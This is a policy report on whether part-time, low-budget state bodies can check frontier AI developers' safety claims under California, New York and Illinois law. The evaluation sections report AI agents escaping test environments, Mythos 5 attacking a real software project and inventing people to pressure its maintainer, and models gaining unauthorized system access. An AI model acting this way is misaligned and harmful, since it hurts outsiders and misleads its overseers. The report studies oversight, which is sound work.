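# Technical capacity in part-time, low-budget public bodies that oversee AI

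## The public bodies and what they are asked to judge

Several American states now use small or new bodies, or ones set up for other work, to oversee the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. California sends the companies' reports to its emergency-management agency. New York has opened an office inside its financial regulator. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists Illinois as the third state with such a law. Illinois relies on its own emergency agency and has added an unpaid cabinet of advisers. In many other places, responsibility for AI belongs to a part-time board, task force or legislature whose members hold other jobs and are unpaid or paid for only part of their time.

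The three state laws use mostly the same terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, the companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define by the size and cause of the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

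The states are acting without a federal law of this kind and against some federal resistance. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and announced a task force to challenge conflicting state laws (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday).

### Study groups, cabinets, offices and a board that never met

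The most common arrangement is the temporary study group. In August 2025, *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) counted 34 states that were studying AI. Of these, 24 had created a group for the purpose and ten had left the work to a standing committee of the legislature. The Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Task Force in Guam, a US territory, is a fairly typical group. It has eleven voting members, and is chaired by the senator who leads the legislature's technology committee, with the government's chief technology officer as deputy. According to a table of such groups from the Kansas Health Institute (2026), the task force must submit its first progress report four months after it first meets and a final report, with a proposed regulatory framework, within eighteen to twenty months. It dissolves after twenty-four months unless the legislature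 extends it. It can recommend rules for government and private business, but it cannot make or enforce them.

An advisory cabinet differs mainly in being closer to the governor. Governor J.B. Pritzker created the Illinois AI Cabinet by executive order on September 22, 2026. In a press release reprinted in *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards* (Miller, 2026), he promised experts from academia, law, ethics and governance, and senior people from eight state agencies, including the emergency agency, the state police and the utility regulator. He had not yet named the members. The cabinet is unpaid, according to *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation* (Szalinski, 2026). Its many tasks, all advisory, include preparing the state for AI-related incidents, protecting water systems and public buildings from AI-driven attacks, and working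 out whether Illinois could tie data-center tax breaks to safety standards or hold AI companies strictly liable for harm.

New York's body is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a small office within the Department of Financial Services that reports to the department's superintendent. On September 21, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal for developers on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office can write regulations, and the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that these may add new reporting or publication duties, such as providing information after an incident.

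California's law divides the work between two existing agencies. The Office of Emergency Services, which prepares the state for disasters, receives the reports. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" still fit the technology. The emergency office's power to make rules is much narrower than DIGIT's. It may designate a federal reporting rule that developers can follow in place of the state's.

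California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have created a part-time regulatory board called the Board of Frontier Models. The state would have needed approval from the board's nine appointees for its rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should examine developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then convened a temporary group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 grew out of that report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the new bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but lawmakers removed that power and left the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations in its place. So California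 has never tried a board of outside experts with binding power over frontier AI, and evidence on how one might perform has to come from other fields.

### Advising, buying and overseeing

A public body with "AI" in its name may be doing any of three jobs, and a good many do a blend.

Advising lawmakers is the broadest task. The body hears witnesses, does background reading, and recommends bills. It can get a technical point wrong without immediate consequence, because a legislature has to act on its advice before it takes effect.

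Governing the state's own use of AI is closer to ordinary administration. Dawson and colleagues describe a Montana law that limits how state and local government may use AI, requires agencies to disclose their systems, and requires a responsible person to review certain decisions. As the customer, the state can set contract terms, watch a tool work on its own files, and refuse to buy it. Not knowing how a vendor trained its model makes this job harder but rarely impossible, because the state can see much of what goes wrong.

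A state has none of those advantages when it oversees the companies that build advanced models. The developer owns the model, designs most of the tests and writes up the results. The risks may come from a system that the state will never use and the company has not released.

People confuse the jobs partly because legislatures assign them together. Guam's task force must set standards for AI in government decisions and devise a framework for private industry. According to the Kansas Health Institute, a Hawaii bill pending in February 2026 would have created an advisory council with thirteen seats for state officials, led jointly by the chief information officer and the finance director. That group is well suited to deciding what software the state should buy, but the bill would also have had it recommend AI regulations. Skill at buying software only partly carries over to overseeing developers,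 so a state that counts its procurement experts as AI regulators will overestimate its ability to regulate.

Cities and counties have mostly lost the authority to oversee AI in the states that have legislated. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois act gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models. Local governments in these states can still study AI and govern their own use of it.

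### What the developers must write

Under all three laws, developers publish their main safety documents, the two longest, on their own websites rather than filing them with the state. State officials read them there like anyone else.

One of these is the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The California law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, the measures that apply once a model crosses them, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. New York's list is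 the same, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two requirements as identical, but their wording differs slightly. Under the California law, a developer must explain how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This difference will matter only if someone at DIGIT decides that a description is not detailed enough.

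The other published document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must release with each new or substantially changed model. It must include facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages in what they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

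The documents that go to the state are shorter. A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident, but on the reporting form it has to give little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. A large frontier developer must also send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement, a registration form with the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Illinois will also receive a redacted copy of a yearly independent audit. The dates and sums in the table come from the statutes, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

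| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; for incidents, also the Attorney General |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
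| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Every 3 months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every 3 months, or on a schedule DIGIT accepts | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every 2 years | Every year |
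| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the large penalties, and the penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so. New York's amendment cut its maximum from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and California's lawmakers lowered theirs from $10 million. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

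### Which documents need a judge and which need a clerk

A clerk can process a disclosure statement by checking whether it lists the owners and whether the company has paid its share of the office's costs. A clerk can also check the plain facts in a transparency report and whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours.

Safety frameworks are harder to place. Someone with a checklist can confirm in an afternoon that a framework covers all ten subjects. But judging whether its threshold for dangerous biological knowledge is sensible, or whether the promised safeguards would stop a determined user, requires someone who has worked with such tests. SB 53 does not strictly oblige anyone in government to make these harder judgments, since, as the Assembly committee's analysis explains, it sets no particular standard for what developers write. It does, however, penalize a large developer for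 breaking its own framework, and for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If a company writes that its new model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons, the Attorney General needs a test result, an internal record or a witness to show that the statement is false. Showing that it was unreasonable requires someone who knows what a competent developer would have tested. In November 2026, New York's Attorney General announced a unit for such cases, and both that unit and DIGIT will face this problem.

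Incident reports may be among the most difficult documents to judge. The laws define four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, bodily injury or an actual catastrophe, which would be hard to miss. The fourth is a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the developer is likely to see this happen, and the developer makes the first decision about whether it counts. By September 2026, as Spangler reported, AI agents from several developers had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If nobody was hurt and the damage fell short of a catastrophe, such an escape would be reportable only if it fit the clause on deception. That would depend on what the test was for, whether the agent had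 deceived anyone and how much the episode revealed about larger dangers. A state office that cannot assess these technical questions has to accept the company's answers, and if the company has decided that nothing was reportable, the office may never learn that there was anything to assess.

The summaries of internal-use risk consist almost entirely of a company's condensed conclusions about its own unreleased or internally deployed systems, so assessing them takes judgement throughout. The three laws require the state to review incident reports but not these summaries. An agency could comply fully by receiving the summaries every quarter and storing them securely.

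The laws are transparency laws, so the state was never meant to be the only reader. Academics, journalists, rival companies and safety groups can scrutinize the published frameworks, and some of them know more than any state office will. But they cannot check incident reports and internal-use summaries, which all three states exempt from their public-records laws. The agency may share these documents with other parts of government, but outside critics will see incidents only in an anonymized yearly report, due from California in January 2027, from New York a year later and from Illinois a year after that. The agency's own expertise therefore matters most for the documents outsiders cannot see. Whistleblowers can partly make up for this lack of outside scrutiny. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks and report dangers to the state, but New York's RAISE Act has no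 such protection, as Morrison Foerster observed.

### Technical capacity

Technical capacity here means a public body's ability to check a technical claim and reject it on its own evidence. It is separate from legal power. DIGIT could write a regulation that requires more documentation from developers, but its staff would be no better able to tell whether the documentation was right. Technical capacity is also separate from general knowledge of AI, since a body may know a lot about AI and still be unable to tell that a particular test result is wrong.

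An agency has "evidence of its own" if the developer did not choose everything that the agency saw. The agency does not need a state laboratory for this. It could use a test that it commissions from a university, raw results that its own staff can re-analyze, or a document from an employee. A second summary from the same company would not count, however detailed. SB 53 addresses this problem in one narrow area by requiring the Department of Technology, when it proposes new definitions, to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify. The law does not extend that aim to developers' statements about risk.

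Most of what developers write will presumably be accurate, and an agency can accept it without harm. But a company may state that a model is safe enough when the statement is wrong or badly supported, and the only people in government with the file may be a few officials or a part-time board. Can they reject the claim on evidence of their own, or must they take the company's word?

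## What it takes to evaluate an advanced AI system

Whether an official can reject a developer's claim depends largely on what kind of checking the claim needs. A careful person can read a safety framework in a few days. A national institute took most of three months, with the developer's help, to find out why an AI model had attacked strangers on the internet. Three other tasks fall between these in difficulty: checking the evidence behind a risk claim, running public tests, and testing for dangerous capabilities with specialists.

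### Reading a safety framework

Reviewing an AI company's safety framework takes time and enough experience of AI testing to notice what is missing. Because these frameworks are public, the reviewer doesn't need access to the model or a computing budget. If a framework sets a threshold for biological weapons, for example, an experienced reviewer will ask which test result would put a model over it, who decides, and whether the company could carry out the promised response in time.

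Forty hours is a reasonable allowance for reading one framework and comparing it with its previous version and a competitor's. Companies change their thresholds, and an official who read only the current framework would not know what the company used to promise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed changes to two of its thresholds in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Both changes were made since its last such report.

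Someone who reads a developer's framework ends up with a list of weak or vague commitments and some questions for the developer. This can be enough to show that the framework is incoherent, but not whether the company follows it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. A reviewer who marks down specific promises that look inadequate but ignores vague ones will reward companies for being vague.

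### Checking the evidence behind a risk claim

Anthropic's August report shows how much there can be to check. One of its main sections covers misalignment, which means a model acting against the intentions of the people who build or use it. The argument that this risk is low runs to more than 60 pages and rests on eight claims, several of which have subclaims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment the company knows about. A reviewer has to judge whether the tests support each claim and how much of the argument still holds if one claim fails.

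METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20, 2026. They called their work "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

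METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall level of risk as of July 2026. But it attributed that level mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing the withheld examples, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A state official with only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring, however carefully they read it.

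Reviewers of this kind sometimes reject a developer's argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update described. For this work, too, METR had seen material that the public had not.

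With more access, reviewers can reach better-informed conclusions, but outsiders find those conclusions harder to check. METR later used extensive internal data to study how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. To settle that disagreement, a regulator would need the redacted material and someone able to interpret it, since METR itself found that much of it had several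 plausible readings.

### Running public tests

A public test, or benchmark, is a set of tasks that anyone can use, with a fixed scoring method. An engineer with an ordinary customer account can often run one in a few days, and the result counts as the state's own evidence.

Simple tests are cheap. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The attempts covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. Free testing software also reduces the engineering work.

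Long tasks cost much more. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text by which companies bill for model use. Performance was still improving at that limit. Assuming, for illustration, an average price of $5 per million tokens, one attempt with the full budget costs $500 and a hundred cost $50,000. A state could pay that for one model, but probably not for every release. If it stopped early to save money, it would underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do.

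Benchmarks also test the wrong thing for some purposes. A customer account gives access only to the released model with its safety filters on, so the results reveal little about an unreleased model, or about what the same model could do for someone who got past the filters. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, and a score means little until someone has estimated how hard the tasks are for people. METR has worked on these problems for years, and it credits eleven contributors on its November 2026 update. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track were getting harder to measure. A small office could reasonably use public tests to spot-check a developer's published scores, but a good result would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

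### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network requires people who know how to do those things. Testers usually also need access to the model before release, a way to switch off its filters, and a secure place to run it. Only the developer can provide early access and a way to switch off the filters, and it normally does so by agreement.

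The terms of an evaluator's agreement with a developer affect what its tests can establish. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, using the company's programming interface, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It concluded that the model was substantially better than an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with verifiable results. That judgment rested mainly on one programming task and on what Anthropic had told METR. METR made its observations on September 23 and published them on November 9, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary.

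Governments have built full-time bodies for this work. The UK started AISI's forerunner with £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute was reporting more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and has had far less money. In the 2024 budget, Congress allowed CAISI's forerunner up to $10 million. Both budgets may have changed since, but even $10 million would be a very large budget for a state task force.

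Even well-funded testers get ambiguous results. The simulated networks in AISI's cyber tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a successful attack did not establish that the model could break into a well-defended system. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for sabotage, including a pre-release snapshot of one. It found no confirmed sabotage but frequent refusals, which give testers little idea of how a model would have behaved had it done the task.

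### Investigating an incident

In July 2026 AISI had to investigate its own tests. It had given AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

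The behavior began on July 25. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It noticed the behavior on July 28, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all the runs with automated scans and expert reading to establish what had happened.

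Establishing why Mythos 5 carried out the attack took much longer. It had referred to its targets as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model carry on, with another program simulating the internet's responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

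After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Mistaking real people for simulated ones therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The replays also showed that interviewing a model can mislead an overseer. An overseer who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would often have got the right answer from a model that was about to attack.

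The team then built 100 simulated scenarios, ran eight models through them, and found similar attacks by other models. This work required the complete transcripts, the models' full written reasoning, versions of the models with the cyber filters off, and software that could imitate the internet convincingly. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could see the unredacted records. The study has six named authors and appeared on October 23, twelve weeks after the incident. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day.

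Even with this much cooperation, the researchers could not answer some questions. They excluded one model, GPT-6 Astra, from the replays because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results. They suspected that Mythos 5's training had carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would have needed detailed information about the training to find out.

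Investigators can also miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. The search had left out some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January, among them. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude's review of them turned up no further case of similar severity. A state office could not repeat a search on that scale, but it could ask which transcripts the company had left out if it had staff who knew to raise the question.

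### An hours budget for a volunteer board

A state that appoints fifteen volunteers who each give six hours a month would get 1,080 hours of work a year. If only four of them have technical training, 288 of those hours would be technical.

Suppose also that the board covers five large developers and sees everything they write. Each year, every developer sends four summaries of the risks from its internal use of models and releases three models, with a report for each. The twenty summaries take 200 hours at 10 hours each, five safety frameworks take 200 hours at 40 hours each, and the fifteen model reports take 300 hours at 20 hours each. The total is 700 hours, nearly two and a half times what the four trained members can give, and it excludes meetings, running tests and looking into incidents.

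All of these figures are assumptions, and some matter much more than others. Each row of the table below changes one part of the original case.

| Assumption | Technical hours available | Technical hours needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original case | 288 | 700 |
| Ten members have technical training | 720 | 700 |
| All fifteen members have technical training | 1,080 | 700 |
| Meetings take a third of members' time | 192 | 700 |
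| Ten developers to cover | 288 | 1,400 |
| Quicker reading: 4 hours a summary, 15 a framework, 8 a model report | 288 | 275 |
| One full-time technical employee, with 1,600 hours a year for this work | 1,888 | 700 |
| One serious incident, at 650 hours | 288 | 1,350 |

The figure for an incident is a rough estimate. It assumes that the AISI study's six authors each spent a quarter of every 35-hour week on it between the incident and publication, which comes to about 650 hours. The actual total may well be higher.

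Choosing different members or hiring one suitable person would close the gap. Reading faster would too, but a board that spends eight hours on a model report will mostly be checking that it is complete and makes sense. The other eleven volunteers could take over some of that work, such as comparing a framework with last year's version and listing the changes.

Even a board with enough hours would have trouble finishing its work in time. One volunteer working six hours a month would need almost seven months to read a framework properly, which a full-time employee could do in a week. Four volunteers working together would need about seven weeks if they did nothing else, and two new model reports would arrive in that time.

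### Must an overseer run its own tests?

People who want stronger oversight disagree about whether a public body has to test models itself or can rely on informed readers with the legal power to demand evidence.

The best argument for testing is that a body that only reads documents depends on what the developer has chosen to investigate. AISI found the attacks by Mythos 5 because it ran the model in conditions it chose, and no demand for documents would have produced those transcripts beforehand. Cotra likewise thinks that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence, and that companies' claims are not yet precise enough for auditing to be the main task. But she also wants companies to publish far more evidence, and investigators to share theirs so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. If that happened, a body that cannot run its own tests would be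 much better off.

Those who favor informed readers can point to METR's October review, in which three people read one confidential report, ran no new tests for the purpose, and had serious criticisms of the company's case. For a small office, this looks far more achievable than copying AISI. Testing also carries risks. AISI had decided with earlier models that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and by its own account did not revisit that decision quickly enough. A state office with two engineers would be more likely to make such a mistake, and its weaker tests might falsely reassure people.

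Even specialist evaluators currently work largely by permission, so legal power matters to them as well as to public bodies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to the companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Since then, according to the Japanese news report *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Internal Access* (Akinai, 2026), six METR staff have gained nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are better than those of the October review, but they do not resolve the objection about authority, since Anthropic still decides whether to grant access. A state can make its demands binding, though it would struggle to find six such specialists for even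 one company.

The case for readers is the stronger one for a small public body, but it has two weak points. First, a power to demand records covers only records that exist. If a company never tested whether its model would attack outsiders during a long task, the state needs either the power to order a test or the money to commission one. Second, METR's readers belong to an organization that tests models for a living, and its testing informs its reviews. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it drew on its own measurements of the model, which it had not collected for that review. Someone who has never run such a test will find it harder to tell when a developer's result is implausibly good.

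A state could do without a laboratory if it had the right to see unredacted evidence, at least one employee with real testing experience, and a way to have an outside group run tests when that evidence was not enough. New York's DIGIT might get some of that access through its power to write regulations, but California's emergency office would need a new law to get it.

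## Budgets, pay and hiring

Under the assumptions in the hours budget above, two full-time employees with experience of testing AI models could read everything that five large developers write in a year and still have more than three quarters of their time left for incidents. California's governor proposed two posts for the office that receives developers' reports, but mainly to set up the reporting channels.

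### California's proposed posts

Governor Newsom's 2026-27 budget included two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to carry out SB 53. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), this would pay for one channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and another for developers to confidentially submit summaries of catastrophic risk. The budget description leaves out the office's duty to review the incident reports.

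In the same document, the governor proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. The comparison shows that the state treated frontier AI as a routine addition to the office's work. It doesn't show that pets were a higher priority than catastrophic risk, because hundreds of local governments have evacuation plans and only a handful of companies train frontier models. The office would have 1,914 positions in all, about one in a thousand of them for SB 53.

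Lawmakers passed the bill without a published estimate of what the emergency office would need. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) analyzed the bill that August, when the Attorney General was still supposed to receive the incident reports. His Department of Justice expected to need eight positions and about $2 million a year to set up the reporting system, review reports, investigate and enforce. Lawmakers then made the emergency office the recipient of the reports, too late for the analysis to include its costs. The governor still proposed eight positions for Justice, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. Since Justice no longer has to run the reporting system, either its staff will have some time for difficult technical questions or its original estimate was rough.

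The eight posts were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the Department of Justice's consumer protection section, with extra money for outside consultants. The department could fill one of the analyst or IT posts with someone who has evaluated AI models, but the description doesn't require it to. It told lawmakers it could not take on the work without new funding.

The table compares these requests with others in the same budget. The amount per position is the total requested divided by the number of positions. It is not a salary figure, since the money may also have to cover benefits, equipment and consultants.

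| Proposed for 2026-27 | Positions | Amount | Amount per position | Source of money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| SB 53, emergency office | 2 | $618,000 | $309,000 | General Fund |
| SB 53, Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | $275,000 | General Fund |
| Guide to cooperation on AI and cybersecurity, emergency office | 2 | $717,000 | $359,000 | General Fund |
| AI Transparency Act, Justice | 4 | $1.2 million | $300,000 | Penalties from consumer cases |
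| Illegal online gambling, Justice | 3 | $1.1 million | $367,000 | Penalties from consumer cases |
| Pets in evacuation plans, emergency office | 3 | $668,000 | $223,000 | General Fund |

On March 5, 2026, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving all these requests open, so the enacted amounts may differ. California's budget year starts in July, six months after SB 53 took effect, so the two agencies would have had to start without this money even if the legislature approved the requests in full.

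In its gambling request, Justice asked for two attorneys and a legal secretary, and planned to hire financial and software consultants and expert witnesses as needed. It expected this team to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. A case over a false statement about a frontier model could easily take as long, and the developer might have replaced the model several times before a court decided. By that measure, the eight SB 53 posts might be enough for a few lawsuits at once, but Justice would have to choose its cases carefully, and it would need technical judgment to do that before hiring any expert witnesses.

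### More money is not enough

The emergency office's recent record with another technology suggests that a bigger budget would not be enough either. The office first estimated that a new digital system for emergency calls would cost $132 million over five years, but it has spent $456.6 million on the system since 2019. It had expected to finish by 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. In late 2024 it paused the project because of problems at the first 23 dispatch centers to start moving their voice calls to the new system. Reports described lost and misrouted calls at those centers.

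California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on the budget, found that the emergency office still had not explained whether the regional networks had failed technically or it had coordinated its vendors badly. The analysts recommended pausing the new plan until the emergency office could answer such questions, and suggested an independent evaluation as a fallback. The Senate subcommittee's staff added that the emergency office's earlier updates had omitted or understated significant problems.

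This was a large construction project, so the comparison with reading AI companies' reports is loose. But the state was the customer and its dispatchers could notice when calls went missing, so the vendors' work should have been easier to judge than an AI developer's. An office that has trouble diagnosing a system it is paying for will probably have more trouble with an AI system it has never seen.

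### New York's first hires

New York took nine months to go from signing the RAISE Act to appointing a full-time employee. Governor Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025. She signed the amendment that created DIGIT on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She announced Marc Gilman's appointment on September 21, just over three months before the law took effect.

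Spangler reported that Gilman, a technology lawyer, also teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school. A lawyer with that background is a sensible first hire for an office that has to write regulations and register companies quickly. DIGIT opened its portal seven weeks after the announcement, but registration is mostly clerical. The office's technical capacity will depend largely on whether the next few hires include an engineer.

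The Attorney General's enforcement unit, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, is newer still. Letitia James announced it on November 17, 2026, about six weeks before the law took effect, and EconoTimes reported that hiring was underway. The unit's leader, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. New York chose people with legal backgrounds as both DIGIT's deputy director and the head of ASSET. Either body may have hired engineers without announcing it.

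ASSET will also cover consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It will help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children, and on intimate images made or altered with AI. It must also draft policy proposals and lend technical expertise to other investigations in the office. The chatbot and image cases will have identifiable victims and products that investigators can examine. A doubtful claim in a frontier developer's risk summary may involve neither, so a small unit with this much other work could easily put off investigating it.

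Some of New York's money for testing has gone outside DIGIT, to a new center at the state university's Binghamton campus. Daws (2026), in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, reported that the center would test frontier systems independently. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported $55 million in backing for it. If DIGIT can use the center, it may need few engineers of its own, but it would still need someone to choose the tests and notice when a result looks wrong.

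### Most state AI officers do a different job

Other states have also been hiring AI officials, mostly to manage the government's own use of AI. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), which represents the heads of state technology departments, surveyed 33 states and territories for a report published in November 2026. According to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026), NASCIO counted at least 46 states with someone in charge of AI, including 25 where that person's title mentioned AI. In 2023, fewer than 20% of states had a chief AI officer or similar role.

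In the survey, 56% of these officers said their state had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% named too few staff as one of their biggest challenges. In an earlier NASCIO survey, reported by Smart Cities Dive, only 25% of state chief information officers had dedicated money for AI. Funding has probably improved since then, though the two surveys covered different officials.

Their authority is limited even inside government. While 72% had jurisdiction over every executive agency, only 44% could set statewide AI policies on their own, and just over half could enforce them. Most held posts that the state's chief information officer had created by directive, without a law or an executive order. Such posts can be created quickly and presumably abolished as quickly. Of the respondents, 76% were the first to hold their job in its current form.

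The survey provides little evidence about whether states can oversee frontier developers, because these officers mostly write rules for state employees, review agencies' proposed uses of AI and organize training. Of the respondents, 97% came from states with AI policies or guidance. That is an achievement, but skill at writing such policies, like skill at buying software, only partly carries over to overseeing developers.

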